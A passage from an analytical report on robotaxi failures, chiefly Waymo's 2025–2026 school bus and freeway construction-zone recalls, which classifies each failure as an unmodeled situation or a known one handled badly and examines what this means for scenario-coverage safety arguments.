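Responding to a stopped school bus takes less judgment than estimating the depth of floodwater. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, as NHTSA pointed out in CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. Waymo's vehicles drove on even though their software contained a rule for this situation.

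### How a courtesy to buses overrode the duty to stop

Waymo designs its vehicles to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. According to Waymo, this feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. That changed with the release of August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The failure then unfolded in four steps:

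1. The vehicle slowed or stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. Because of the new prediction method, the software concluded that the vehicle might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software ranked getting out of the way above staying put.
4. The vehicle drove on while the bus was still showing its signals.

Waymo does not explain why the new method led to the second step. The software may have predicted that the school bus would pull away within seconds, as a city bus does once its passengers are on board.

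An example with invented numbers shows how a new prediction method can make a robotaxi break a rule whose penalty hasn't changed. Suppose the planner's penalty for passing a stopped school bus is 100 points. The penalty for blocking a priority vehicle is 150 points, multiplied by the predicted probability that the robotaxi is blocking one. If the old method puts that probability at 10 percent, the penalty for staying is 15 points and the robotaxi stays. If the new method puts it at 80 percent, the penalty for staying is 120 points and the robotaxi passes the bus. Both versions use the same penalties, so the weakness existed before August, but the old predictions never exposed it.

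Waymo changed the ranking in the third step so that the software no longer puts moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. In the example, this amounts to raising the 100 points until no predicted blockage can outweigh them. The vehicle should then stay stopped even if its prediction is wrong.

This was a known situation handled badly, because the software had a rule for school buses but another goal overrode it. Waymo fixed the problem by changing a priority. By Waymo's account, it was also a regression. Waymo has not said whether it reran its school bus tests on the August release. The software could have passed such a test if the test ended as soon as the vehicle stopped. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers every relevant test and simulation, and every relevant design change since March 2020. Waymo's answers could show what it had tested before the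 release.

The first event Waymo traced to this behavior came on September 22, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while studying an increase in how often Waymo vehicles passed school buses with the stop arm out. On October 30, Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and updated the fleet between November 5 and 17. The company linked 12 citations to the behavior, all between September 25 and November 14.

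### Vehicles that never slowed down

Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that this explanation does not match the videos. Many show vehicles that did not visibly stop or even slow down, and at least one vehicle stopped only when it was almost past the bus. The vehicles that stopped and then drove on were generally not making room for the bus. Koopman adds that a loading school bus won't move until its door is closed and its signals are off, so a robotaxi has no reason to get out of its way.

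Waymo's explanation may still fit some of the incidents. In the Atlanta case that prompted the federal investigation, a Waymo vehicle came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. Because the car was directly in front of the bus, the software could plausibly have concluded that it was blocking the bus. A car coming the other way on a wide street is much less likely to block it. A car that never slowed had not begun to yield, so its behavior needs another explanation, such as software that missed the bus's lights.

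The dates raise a similar doubt. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first happened in May, the August release cannot have caused it. However, Koopman dates the start of Atlanta's problems to September.

NHTSA and Waymo also defined the problem differently. NHTSA's investigation covers any Waymo vehicle that passes a school bus while the stop arm is out, but Waymo's recall covers only vehicles that yielded and then started moving too early. The recall therefore leaves out vehicles that never slowed down, so Waymo could completely fix the defect it described and its vehicles could still pass school buses with the stop arm out.

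### Violations after the November fix

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, claimed that the November updates had brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). By then, the Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. At least five came after Waymo told the district about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo was updating vehicles until November 17, so some of those five may have involved vehicles running the old software.

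That excuse does not apply to the later violations. A district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the December recall, and the district had documented 23 incidents by January 23, 2026, when the NTSB opened an investigation.

Koopman disputes the comparison with human drivers. He counts 24 violations among about 200 local Waymo vehicles, or 12 per 100 vehicles, and puts the figure for human drivers in Austin at roughly 1 percent. But Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week when NHTSA estimated its size at 2,000 vehicles. That is 1,000 miles a week per vehicle, perhaps four times as much as a private car. Adjusting for distance would reduce the gap from a factor of 12 to about 3. Most of the 24 violations also happened before the fix was completed, so they can't refute a claim about performance after it. The most useful figure would be violations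 per school bus encountered, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each vehicle has encountered.

The district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo declined. Instead, Waymo and the district together collected data on school buses with different light patterns and in different conditions. This suggests the vehicles had trouble recognizing the signals, a problem Waymo does not mention in its recall report.

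The data collection did not solve the problem quickly. Waymo had announced it by mid-January, but the company claims only to have had no citations "since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026), so police were probably still issuing them until about then. The period without citations also includes the summer holidays, and many violations go unrecorded in districts without cameras on their buses.

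NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and opened a "recall query", which examines whether a remedy worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026), an entry in an online register of robot incidents, lists the query as RQ26006, opened on November 6 and covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as saying it opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date.

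The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only two months before the fix, while NHTSA could count almost a year of incidents afterward. Suppose there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the eight school months that followed. Then 60 percent came after the fix, but the monthly rate fell from 20 to 7.5. Even with such an improvement, Waymo could have left a defect that endangers children.

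### A remote assistant's wrong answer

Changing the software's priorities would not have removed the cause of one of the later violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m. in clear weather. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop for it.

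The Waymo vehicle then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo vehicle and one after. Nobody was hurt.

The question refers to this situation, so Waymo had clearly planned for it. This was a known situation handled badly, but much of the mistake happened outside the driving software. The software would have passed a simulated test in which the assistant always answers correctly. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

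Waymo could also have given the single answer too much weight. Suppose the software is unsure and puts the probability of active signals at 50 percent, and that assistants are wrong 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability is

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 2 percent

As with floodwater, if wrongly proceeding is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the vehicle should stay put when the probability that proceeding is a mistake exceeds about 0.1 percent. One "No" is therefore not enough for the vehicle to proceed. A second "No" from another assistant would lower the probability to 0.04 percent if the two assistants made their mistakes independently, but they might not, because both would be looking at the same images.

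### Two possible causes for driving into construction zones

In the spring of 2026, Waymo vehicles drove into closed parts of freeways 13 times, according to Waymo. In Phoenix, one vehicle on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones the authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put in place "operational mitigations" that included better awareness of freeway closures. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones separating an open lane from a closed one and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

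Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These two causes imply different things about whether the situation was known.

| Cause | What the vehicle registered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority | A construction zone and another hazard, which it rated as worse | Known situation handled badly |
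| Failure to recognize a type of closure that Waymo had provided for | An open lane or ramp | Known situation handled badly |
| Failure to recognize a type of closure that Waymo had not provided for, and that calls for a different response | An open lane or ramp | Unmodeled |

For Phoenix, the evidence favors a known situation handled badly, but less strongly than in the school bus case. Waymo states that the vehicles "did not recognize" the closures, which rules out the first row. Waymo knew about the general hazard. NHTSA's 2024 evaluation of its driving also covered reports of vehicles entering construction zones (Asianet Newsable, 2025). Closed freeway ramps are also an ordinary part of roadwork, so Waymo's engineers had good reason to include them in the catalog. The last row is still arguable, because a closed ramp requires finding another route, while a closed lane only requires moving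 over, and a catalog with only lane closures would not cover ramps.

Waymo also uses "and/or" for the Bay Area entries and does not name the other freeway hazards. Suppose the hazard is a truck drifting toward the robotaxi's lane. If the planner rates the truck as a serious danger and the coned-off lane as only slightly undesirable, it will steer into the closed lane. Cones on a freeway can stand tens of meters apart, so software that treats each one as a separate obstacle will find plenty of room between them. Entering the closed lane could be right for a moment if the only alternative were a crash, but the vehicle should then slow down and get out. Waymo's vehicles could instead enter such zones and "drive at speed".

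If the software failed to recognize the zone, changing its priorities would not have helped. Waymo has not published the vehicle data that would show whether each car had labeled the lane as closed before entering it. All seven entries happened on one day, so several may have involved the same closure, just as two collisions in Phoenix involved the same towed pickup.

Waymo's June remedy addressed both explanations. The new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it may already be inside one, which limits the harm if the first two changes fail. Waymo also expanded what its remote assistants could do for a vehicle in a construction zone. It began installing the software on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25, and finished the updates by June 29.

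### The return to the freeway and California's ban

The incursions resumed within months. Waymo vehicles were involved in eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

Another robotaxi tried to pass a California Highway Patrol car that was conducting a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold all lanes behind them. It moved onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also cited three cases of robotaxis entering construction zones in Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The department barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways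 in mid-November, calling their use there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide.

On November 19, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, reported as 26E086. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company says a vehicle may enter a closed lane and continue in it under "unusual circumstances." There were 11 incidents in six weeks, after 13 in the spring, so it is hard to call the circumstances unusual for the fleet. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed.

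Press reports disagree about the size of this recall and of a second one that Waymo filed the same day. Rivers, who draws on the recall documents, gives 4,488 vehicles for each, while The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871. The larger figure is probably right, because 3,871 was the number in the June recall, which covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system. The November recalls also cover the sixth generation.

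### A police officer hidden from view

The second recall, reported as 26E087, concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It follows a crash on May 8, 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes. A Waymo vehicle stopped at an intersection when an officer signaled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the vehicle rolled forward into a car that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This is probably the Austin crash that Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes, which happened that month at 8 mph and caused no reported injuries.

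The vehicle correctly interpreted the officer's instruction but did not retain it once the officer was out of view. A driver told to stop stays stopped even if a truck blocks the view of the officer. Because the correct response did not change, under the response test this was a known situation handled badly. A simulated test in which the officer stays in view would not have exposed the weakness.

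When a vehicle loses sight of an officer, the last instruction should stay in force until the officer gives a new signal or until the vehicle has a clear view and nobody is directing traffic. A fixed time limit would be worse because the officer may be hidden for different lengths of time. A 12-meter bus crossing at 5 m/s hides a person for about two and a half seconds, and a line of traffic can do so for much longer. With a one-second limit, the vehicle may set off too early, and with a fixed one-minute wait, it may block the intersection after the officer has left.

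Waymo began installing its update in mid-September and finished on November 6, almost six months after the crash. The recall came later partly because the company and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control, according to AutoSpies.

### What a failure after a fix shows

A vehicle recall documents the situation that prompted it, so the developer can no longer call that situation unmodeled if it happens again. The developer can only argue that the new event was a different situation, and the response test helps to judge that argument.

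| Failure after a fix | What Waymo had already changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Awareness of freeway closures and response to them, after the ramp closures in Phoenix | The fix may have been too narrow |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | The priority of staying stopped | Same situation, different cause |
| Construction zones, October and November 2026 | Recognition, priority and speed | Known situation still handled badly |
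| Traffic break, November 2026 | Response to emergency vehicles when the robotaxi may be in a construction zone | Possibly a new variant |

The traffic break is the strongest candidate for an unmodeled scenario. It may involve no cones or closure signs, and the correct response is to stay behind the patrol car rather than move to an open lane, so a catalog of construction zones would not cover it. But highway patrols use traffic breaks routinely, and a company operating on California freeways should have foreseen them. If Waymo's catalog already included traffic breaks, this was also a known scenario handled badly.

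The Bay Area entries may have happened because the fix was too narrow. Advance information about planned closures can keep a vehicle away from a closed ramp, but it does not help the vehicle recognize a row of cones as a barrier. Waymo has not published enough about its April measures to confirm this.

The October and November incursions are harder to excuse because the June remedy addressed both causes Waymo had named. A driver must stay out of a closed lane whatever its layout, so a different layout at these closures would not excuse them. The remedy may have reduced entries into closed lanes per mile, but outsiders can't tell without the freeway mileage. The number of clean encounters needed to prove a fix is a statistical question that affects the whole coverage argument.

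The November fix may have corrected the specific error it targeted, even though the school bus violations continued. Vehicles may have stopped driving off to make way for a bus, while others missed the bus's lights or followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant. But a school bus calls for the same response in all these cases. Waymo had repaired one cause of a known failure, yet it announced that its vehicles were better than human drivers at handling school buses overall.

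A developer can keep its vehicles out of a situation they handle badly even before it has found every cause. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, May and November 2026 before it had a permanent remedy, but it kept operating in Austin during school hours. Koopman suggested avoiding school bus stops at their scheduled times, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The second rule would have kept the vehicle on East Oltorf Street waiting, as long as the software recognized the school bus. It would also leave robotaxis stuck behind empty buses parked at the curb, so Waymo would need a safe way to tell when a bus is out of service.

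## What the public record shows about the balance

The cases so far contain 18 distinct failures, counting two in the Uber crash and three in the Cruise pedestrian crash. In the table, "known" means a known situation handled badly. The confidence rating depends on how directly the evidence shows what the developer had represented or identified before the event.

| Failure | Familiar to ordinary drivers? | Identified by the developer beforehand? | Detected by the vehicle? | What failed | Verdict (confidence) |
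|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber 2018, pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Yes | Partly | Yes, but never as a pedestrian | Path prediction | Unmodeled (medium) |
| Uber 2018, emergency braking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deliberate one-second delay | Known (high) |
| Cruise 2023, articulated bus | Yes | Yes | Yes, the rear section | Motion prediction, after an update | Known (medium) |
| Cruise 2023, pedestrian thrown into the lane | No | No sign of it | Yes, both the woman and the other car | No prediction of a collision between others | Unmodeled (medium) |
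| Cruise 2023, braking for the pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes, as occupied space | Braking began too late | Known (medium) |
| Cruise 2023, pulling over afterwards | Only the rule | Yes | Yes, but as a side impact | Choice of response after a collision | Known (high) |
| Waymo 2022–24, chains and gates | Yes | Yes, by spring 2024 | In some cases | Detection or response | Known (high for the later collisions, low for the earliest) |
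| Waymo 2023, towed pickup | No | No sign of it | Yes | Path prediction | Unmodeled (medium) |
| Waymo 2024, utility pole | Yes | Probably | Yes | Damage score and map | Known (medium) |
| Waymo 2025, school buses | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the vehicle first yielded | Ranking of two goals, after an update | Known (high) |
| Waymo 2025, power outage | Only the dark signals | Only smaller outages | Yes | Capacity of the remote staff | Unmodeled (medium) |
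| Waymo January 2026, school bus | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unsure of its signals | Remote assistant's answer | Known (high) |
| Waymo April 2026, closed freeway ramps | Yes | Probably | No | Recognition | Known (low) |
| Waymo April 2026, flooded road | Yes | Yes | Yes | Choice to slow down instead of stopping | Known (high) |
| Waymo May 2026, police officer hidden from view | Yes | Yes | Yes, until traffic hid the officer | Retaining the instruction | Known (medium) |
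| Waymo May 2026, coned-off freeway lanes | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Recognition, ranking of hazards or both | Known (medium) |
| Waymo October and November 2026, closed freeway lanes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Known (high) |
| Waymo November 2026, traffic break | To many | No sign of it | Unclear | Response to the patrol car | Unmodeled (low) |

### How the definition changes the count

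By these verdicts, which rely on the response test, 5 of the 18 failures happened in unmodeled situations and 13 in known ones.

A stricter definition would count a situation as unmodeled only if the developer had not represented or identified any part of it. This would exclude three of the five cases, because Uber had made some provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, Waymo had been through smaller outages, and Waymo had already changed how its vehicles respond to emergency vehicles near construction zones. That leaves the towed pickup and the woman thrown into the Cruise vehicle's lane, or 2 of 18 (11 percent).

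A looser definition would count a situation as unmodeled if the tests probably didn't include the exact circumstances that triggered the failure, even if the right response was ordinary. This would raise the count to 12 of 18, or 67 percent, by adding seven failures: the bus with its front section hidden, the pullover with a person under the car, the pole without an edge on the map, the hidden officer, the remote assistant's wrong answer, the closed ramps, and the coned-off lanes.

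The choice of definition alone therefore moves the share from 11 to 67 percent. But six failures count as known even under the loose definition: Uber's delayed braking, Cruise's late braking, the chains and gates, the school buses in autumn 2025, the flooded road, and the closed lanes in October and November 2026.

In 10 of the 13 known cases, the company had a rule, a software category or an earlier warning that covered the situation. Classifying the other three cases, the pole, the closed ramps and the coned-off lanes, depends more on inference about what Waymo had provided for. If all three inferences are wrong, the count becomes nearly even, with 8 unmodeled and 10 known.

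The balance changes again when incidents are counted instead of types of failure. Chains and gates account for 16 collisions, closed freeway ramps and lanes for 24 incidents, and Austin's school buses for at least 23 violations. Those three hazards produced at least 63 incidents, compared with five for the towed pickup, the traffic break and the two pedestrian crashes combined. Including the power outage could reverse this, because Waymo vehicles made 1,593 long stops in the affected area that day, though some were unrelated to the outage.

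### Disengagements and a recall with three mechanisms

Recalls are a small sample of failures. Many more appear in reports of disengagements, in which an automated test vehicle hands control to its human driver or the driver takes over. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues at the University of Illinois studied the reports that companies filed in California for 2014 to 2017. Over 1,116,605 miles, 144 test vehicles had 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. That is about one disengagement every 210 miles and 127 disengagements for every accident, so most of these failures would never have appeared in a crash database.

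Data this old describe early prototypes, not today's robotaxis. Even current data would not settle the balance if failures were sorted by the component at fault. "Perception error" could describe a failure involving a pedestrian whose type of clothing nobody had considered, or one in a scenario that the developer had run a thousand times with sensor data that were too clean. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the developer's test records as well as the report from the road.

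One Cruise recall shows why counting each filing as one failure can be arbitrary. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), which Cruise wrote, concerns vehicles that braked unexpectedly when a car or cyclist came up fast from behind. Cruise gives three possible mechanisms. The software could mispredict the path of the road user behind, the sensors could lose precision at such close range, or the software could react wrongly to a supposed danger ahead, unrelated to the road user behind.

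Vehicles routinely follow closely in city traffic, and NHTSA opened its investigation in December 2022 after Cruise reported three rear-end collisions. Any later failure of this kind therefore came from a known situation handled badly. It adds one entry to the table if the table counts situations, or three if it counts mechanisms. Cruise maintained that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. It filed the recall because NHTSA asked it to in order to close the investigation, so a recall is not always a developer's admission that its vehicles did worse than people.

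### Henry Liu's 95 percent

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, as saying that in "like 95%" of disengagements and accidents, the situation is "a very regular, routine situation for humans". His estimate seems to show that most failures came from known scenarios handled badly.

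The figure comes from a spoken remark in Zipper's Bloomberg article, which cites no study, sample or method for it. "Like 95%" sounds more like an expert's impression than a measurement. In the same article, Liu complains that "we don't have the raw data" to judge how safe the vehicles are, but Waymo disputes this and points to the crash and location data it publishes.

The table broadly supports Liu's remark. Thirteen of the 18 failures happened in situations familiar to ordinary drivers. In explaining why it recalls its software, Cruise called the movements of the bus its vehicle hit "reasonable and predictable".

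A situation can be routine for human drivers and still be missing from a company's scenario catalog, as Waymo found with vehicles pulling out of parking spots and driveways. Companies also plan for situations that few drivers ever face. Cruise had designed a response for hitting a pedestrian, and Waymo has simulated an encounter with an elephant.

If Liu's figure is exactly right, 95 of 100 failures happen in routine situations. About two of those failures would be unmodeled if developers had left 2 percent of routine situations out of their catalogs and designs, and 19 would be if they had left out 20 percent. Any of the five failures in unusual situations could also be unmodeled, so the total could be anywhere from 2 to 24. Outsiders cannot use Liu's estimate to narrow that range because they don't know what the catalogs contain. Liu describes the industry's testing programs as "generally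 proprietary" in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles*.

Liu has also explained, in an article summarized by Mcity (2022), that automated vehicles must handle rare occurrences, such as a deer or an oil slick, to become as safe as people. The two statements are compatible because most failures can be routine while a few rare ones do much of the harm. A deer on the road is also a known scenario, even though it is rare.

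Other engineers put more weight on unusual situations. Taskin Padir, a professor at Northeastern University, says in Northeastern Global News' *How safe are self-driving cars really?* that self-driving vehicles will make mistakes, especially in challenging "edge cases", and cannot yet account for every scenario. That is surely true, but the school bus recall that prompted the article concerned a known situation.

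### The child in Santa Monica

Some collisions may fit neither category. On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars had lined up at a stop sign on the other side of the street. The girl got out of the fifth car, went around its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo vehicle, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her, and she had minor injuries.

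Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

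On this account, the vehicle reacted well to a known situation. Waymo's catalog already included people who step out from behind vehicles. The vehicle did better than the human model, so it would presumably have passed a collision avoidance test based on this event. The collision would then be part of the residual risk.

That conclusion takes the 17 mph for granted. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, which in this case was at least

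17² − 6² = 253

A vehicle braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped from any speed up to 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, it would not have hit the girl if she had appeared the same distance ahead. Slowing by 2 mph before anyone came into view could therefore have prevented the collision.

It is harder to decide whether the vehicle should have been driving that slowly. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the vehicle was probably speeding moments before the crash, but that doesn't follow from the published figures. A vehicle that left the slower zone at 15 mph and began to brake 30 feet later would have reached 17 mph by accelerating at about 0.7 m/s², a gentle rate. The vehicle had recently turned the corner from a stop sign,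 so it may well have been accelerating. Its speed record would show whether it had been speeding.

A driver can also obey the speed limit and still be going too fast for the conditions. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28 into whether the vehicle was cautious enough, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave around schools at drop-off and pickup times, including whether they keep to the speed limit, and what the vehicle did after the impact.

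The collision could fall into any of three categories. If 17 mph was a reasonable speed for the school drop-off, the collision was residual risk. If Waymo had planned for drop-offs but its vehicle did not slow down enough, it was a known situation handled badly. If the software only followed speed limits and braked for people once they appeared, the situation was unmodeled, because a drop-off calls for slowing down before anyone steps out. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its findings on March 3. On November 9, the Straits Times still mentioned NHTSA's investigation but reported no outcome.

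### How the record distorts the count

Manufacturers write the recall reports and tend to describe failures as unusual, as Waymo did with the towed pickup and Cruise did with the bus collision. Listing many special conditions makes a situation look new, so it is more likely to be counted as "unmodeled". Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considers Waymo's reports often misleading, according to Northeastern Global News. But companies also like to show that they were already addressing a problem before the regulator contacted them. Waymo's statement that it was already working on chains and gates made that case look more like a "known" one.

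Recalls overrepresent failures in known scenarios. A hazard that causes repeated failures is more likely to attract a regulator's attention, and by the second failure the developer has usually identified it. Engineers also have to understand a failure well enough to describe the defect in a recall.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose a fleet has 10 known hazards that each cause 20 failures a year, and 100 unmodeled ones that each cause a failure once in ten years on average. If the company files a recall only for hazards that cause at least two failures in a year, it will file for all 10 known hazards but, on average, for only 0.5 unmodeled ones. About 95 percent of the recalls would then concern known hazards, even though nine or ten unmodeled hazards had also caused a failure that year. Real companies are less selective. Waymo, for example, filed a recall after a single collision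 with a utility pole.

In the same example, about 90 of the 100 unmodeled hazards cause no failure during the year, so a count of past failures can't include them. This also skews the count toward known scenarios, especially for a fleet that has driven few miles.

Failures in known scenarios can also go unrecorded. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation over one incident in Atlanta, it judged the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents to be "high", partly because of the fleet's mileage. Missing incidents of this kind hardly affect the number of types in the table, since one recorded school bus violation is enough for an entry, but they bias a count of incidents toward "unmodeled".

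Hindsight makes an event look more foreseeable than it was, which makes it easy to assume that the developer must have thought of it. This biases the classification of uncertain cases toward "known". The risk is greatest for the closed freeway ramps, because their classification depends on how ordinary such closures are. It is much lower for the chains and gates, which were classified based on Waymo's own statement.

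Selection, missing hazards and hindsight all bias the count toward known scenarios, so 13 of 18 is probably too high an estimate of their share among all robotaxi weaknesses. It is a better estimate for the failures that have already troubled cities and regulators, because those are the ones that enter the record.

Twelve of the 18 failures are Waymo's. Joseph Young of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Zipper that researchers discuss only Waymo because it has driven enough and voluntarily publishes its mileage, while data on Zoox's and Tesla's robotaxis are too sparse for any conclusion. It is unclear which way Waymo's large share skews the balance. A newer operator has probably modeled fewer situations and will encounter more unmodeled ones, but it has also had less time to correct how it handles the situations it knows. Waymo's balance may shift as it leaves the slower city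 streets where it has done most of its driving. Four of its 12 failures happened on freeways or at their entrances, including the one with the table's least certain "unmodeled" verdict and the one with its least certain "known" verdict.

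## What unmodeled situations do to a coverage argument

Five of the 18 failures probably happened in unmodeled situations. A developer can add each of them to its catalog afterwards, but a coverage argument also makes a claim about situations the vehicle has yet to meet. To get from passed tests to a safe vehicle, the argument needs five premises:

1. The catalog represents the operational design domain.
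2. The unseen share, which is the probability that the next situation belongs to a type not yet observed, is small, and such situations are not unusually severe.
3. Simulated results hold on the road.
4. The score tracks real harm.
5. The results apply to the software that is driving now.

If any of these premises is false, passing the tests doesn't show that the vehicle is safe. Unmodeled situations can make premises 1 and 2 false. Premises 3 to 5 can be false even if the catalog is complete.

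### Comparing the catalog with the domain

Exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical, as *SCOUT* (2025) notes, so developers need a substitute they can measure. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes two, which *What Did I Learn?* (2025) summarizes. Type I coverage measures how much of the operational design domain the recorded driving covers, and Type II measures how much of the recorded driving the catalog's categories cover.

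In a simplified example, a domain with three kinds of road, four kinds of weather, and day and night has 24 combinations. If the recordings include 21 of them, Type I coverage is 88 percent. If the catalog's categories describe 970 of 1,000 recorded hours, Type II coverage is 97 percent.

Both figures can be high while the catalog lacks something important. A recording of the pickup in Phoenix would fit a category such as "slower vehicle in the next lane", so it would count as covered. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* that a method based on predefined tags cannot detect scenarios the tags don't describe. The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

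A more demanding check is to collect events without regard to the catalog and count how many match nothing in it. Waymo did this with its 419 simulated collisions and found no match for 25 percent. A developer could repeat the check every month with new events from the road, as long as it set the matching rules beforehand.

### Errors that only a machine makes

Records of human crashes are a sensible source for a catalog because robotaxis share the road with the same drunk, tired and impatient drivers as everyone else, but these records contain few of the errors that only software makes. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed perception software missing a person next to a light pole and reporting an object where there was only a lane marking, errors that sober drivers rarely make.

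Collecting more human driving data doesn't solve this. If people never make a certain error, there will be no examples of it in a million miles of human driving, or even a trillion.

Recordings of ordinary drives have a related weakness. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that reusing them as tests is generally equivalent to testing at random, and that each new system needs its own tests. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, give the example of a car that moves into a gap between two others. One version of the software changes lanes and leaves too little room, so the test reveals a fault. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same test no longer includes a lane change. Any faults in the cautious version will appear in other situations, which the recordings may not include.

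Waymo also drew on expert analysis and its own driving logs. A fleet's logs can reveal machine errors, but only those that past versions of the software made. Waymo's logs from before August 2025 could not have included cases where a prediction method that didn't exist yet caused its vehicles to leave a stopped school bus.

### How many observations it takes to see a rare type

Premise 2 is partly a question of statistics. Suppose a type of situation makes up a fraction p of the events a fleet logs, where an event is anything the developer chooses to record, such as a conflict with another road user. The chance that a given event is not of this type is 1 − p. If events are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is

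(1 − p)^n

For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. A developer therefore needs about 3/p observations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the type at least once. The table assumes one event per 100 miles and a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's fleet drove when NHTSA put its size at 2,000 vehicles.

| Share of events | Observations needed | Miles | Time for the fleet |
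|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million | 1.5 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 million | 2.9 years |

The rule applies to a single type. If 100 types each make up one event in 10,000, a developer with 30,000 events will have missed about five of them, and the chance that it has seen all 100 is below 1 percent. It needs about 76,000 events for a 95 percent chance of seeing them all.

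### The coupon collector's problem

Finding out how many draws it takes to complete a set is known as the coupon collector's problem. Hauer and colleagues illustrate it with soccer pictures and use it to decide when a developer can stop looking for new types of scenario. Their method has four steps:

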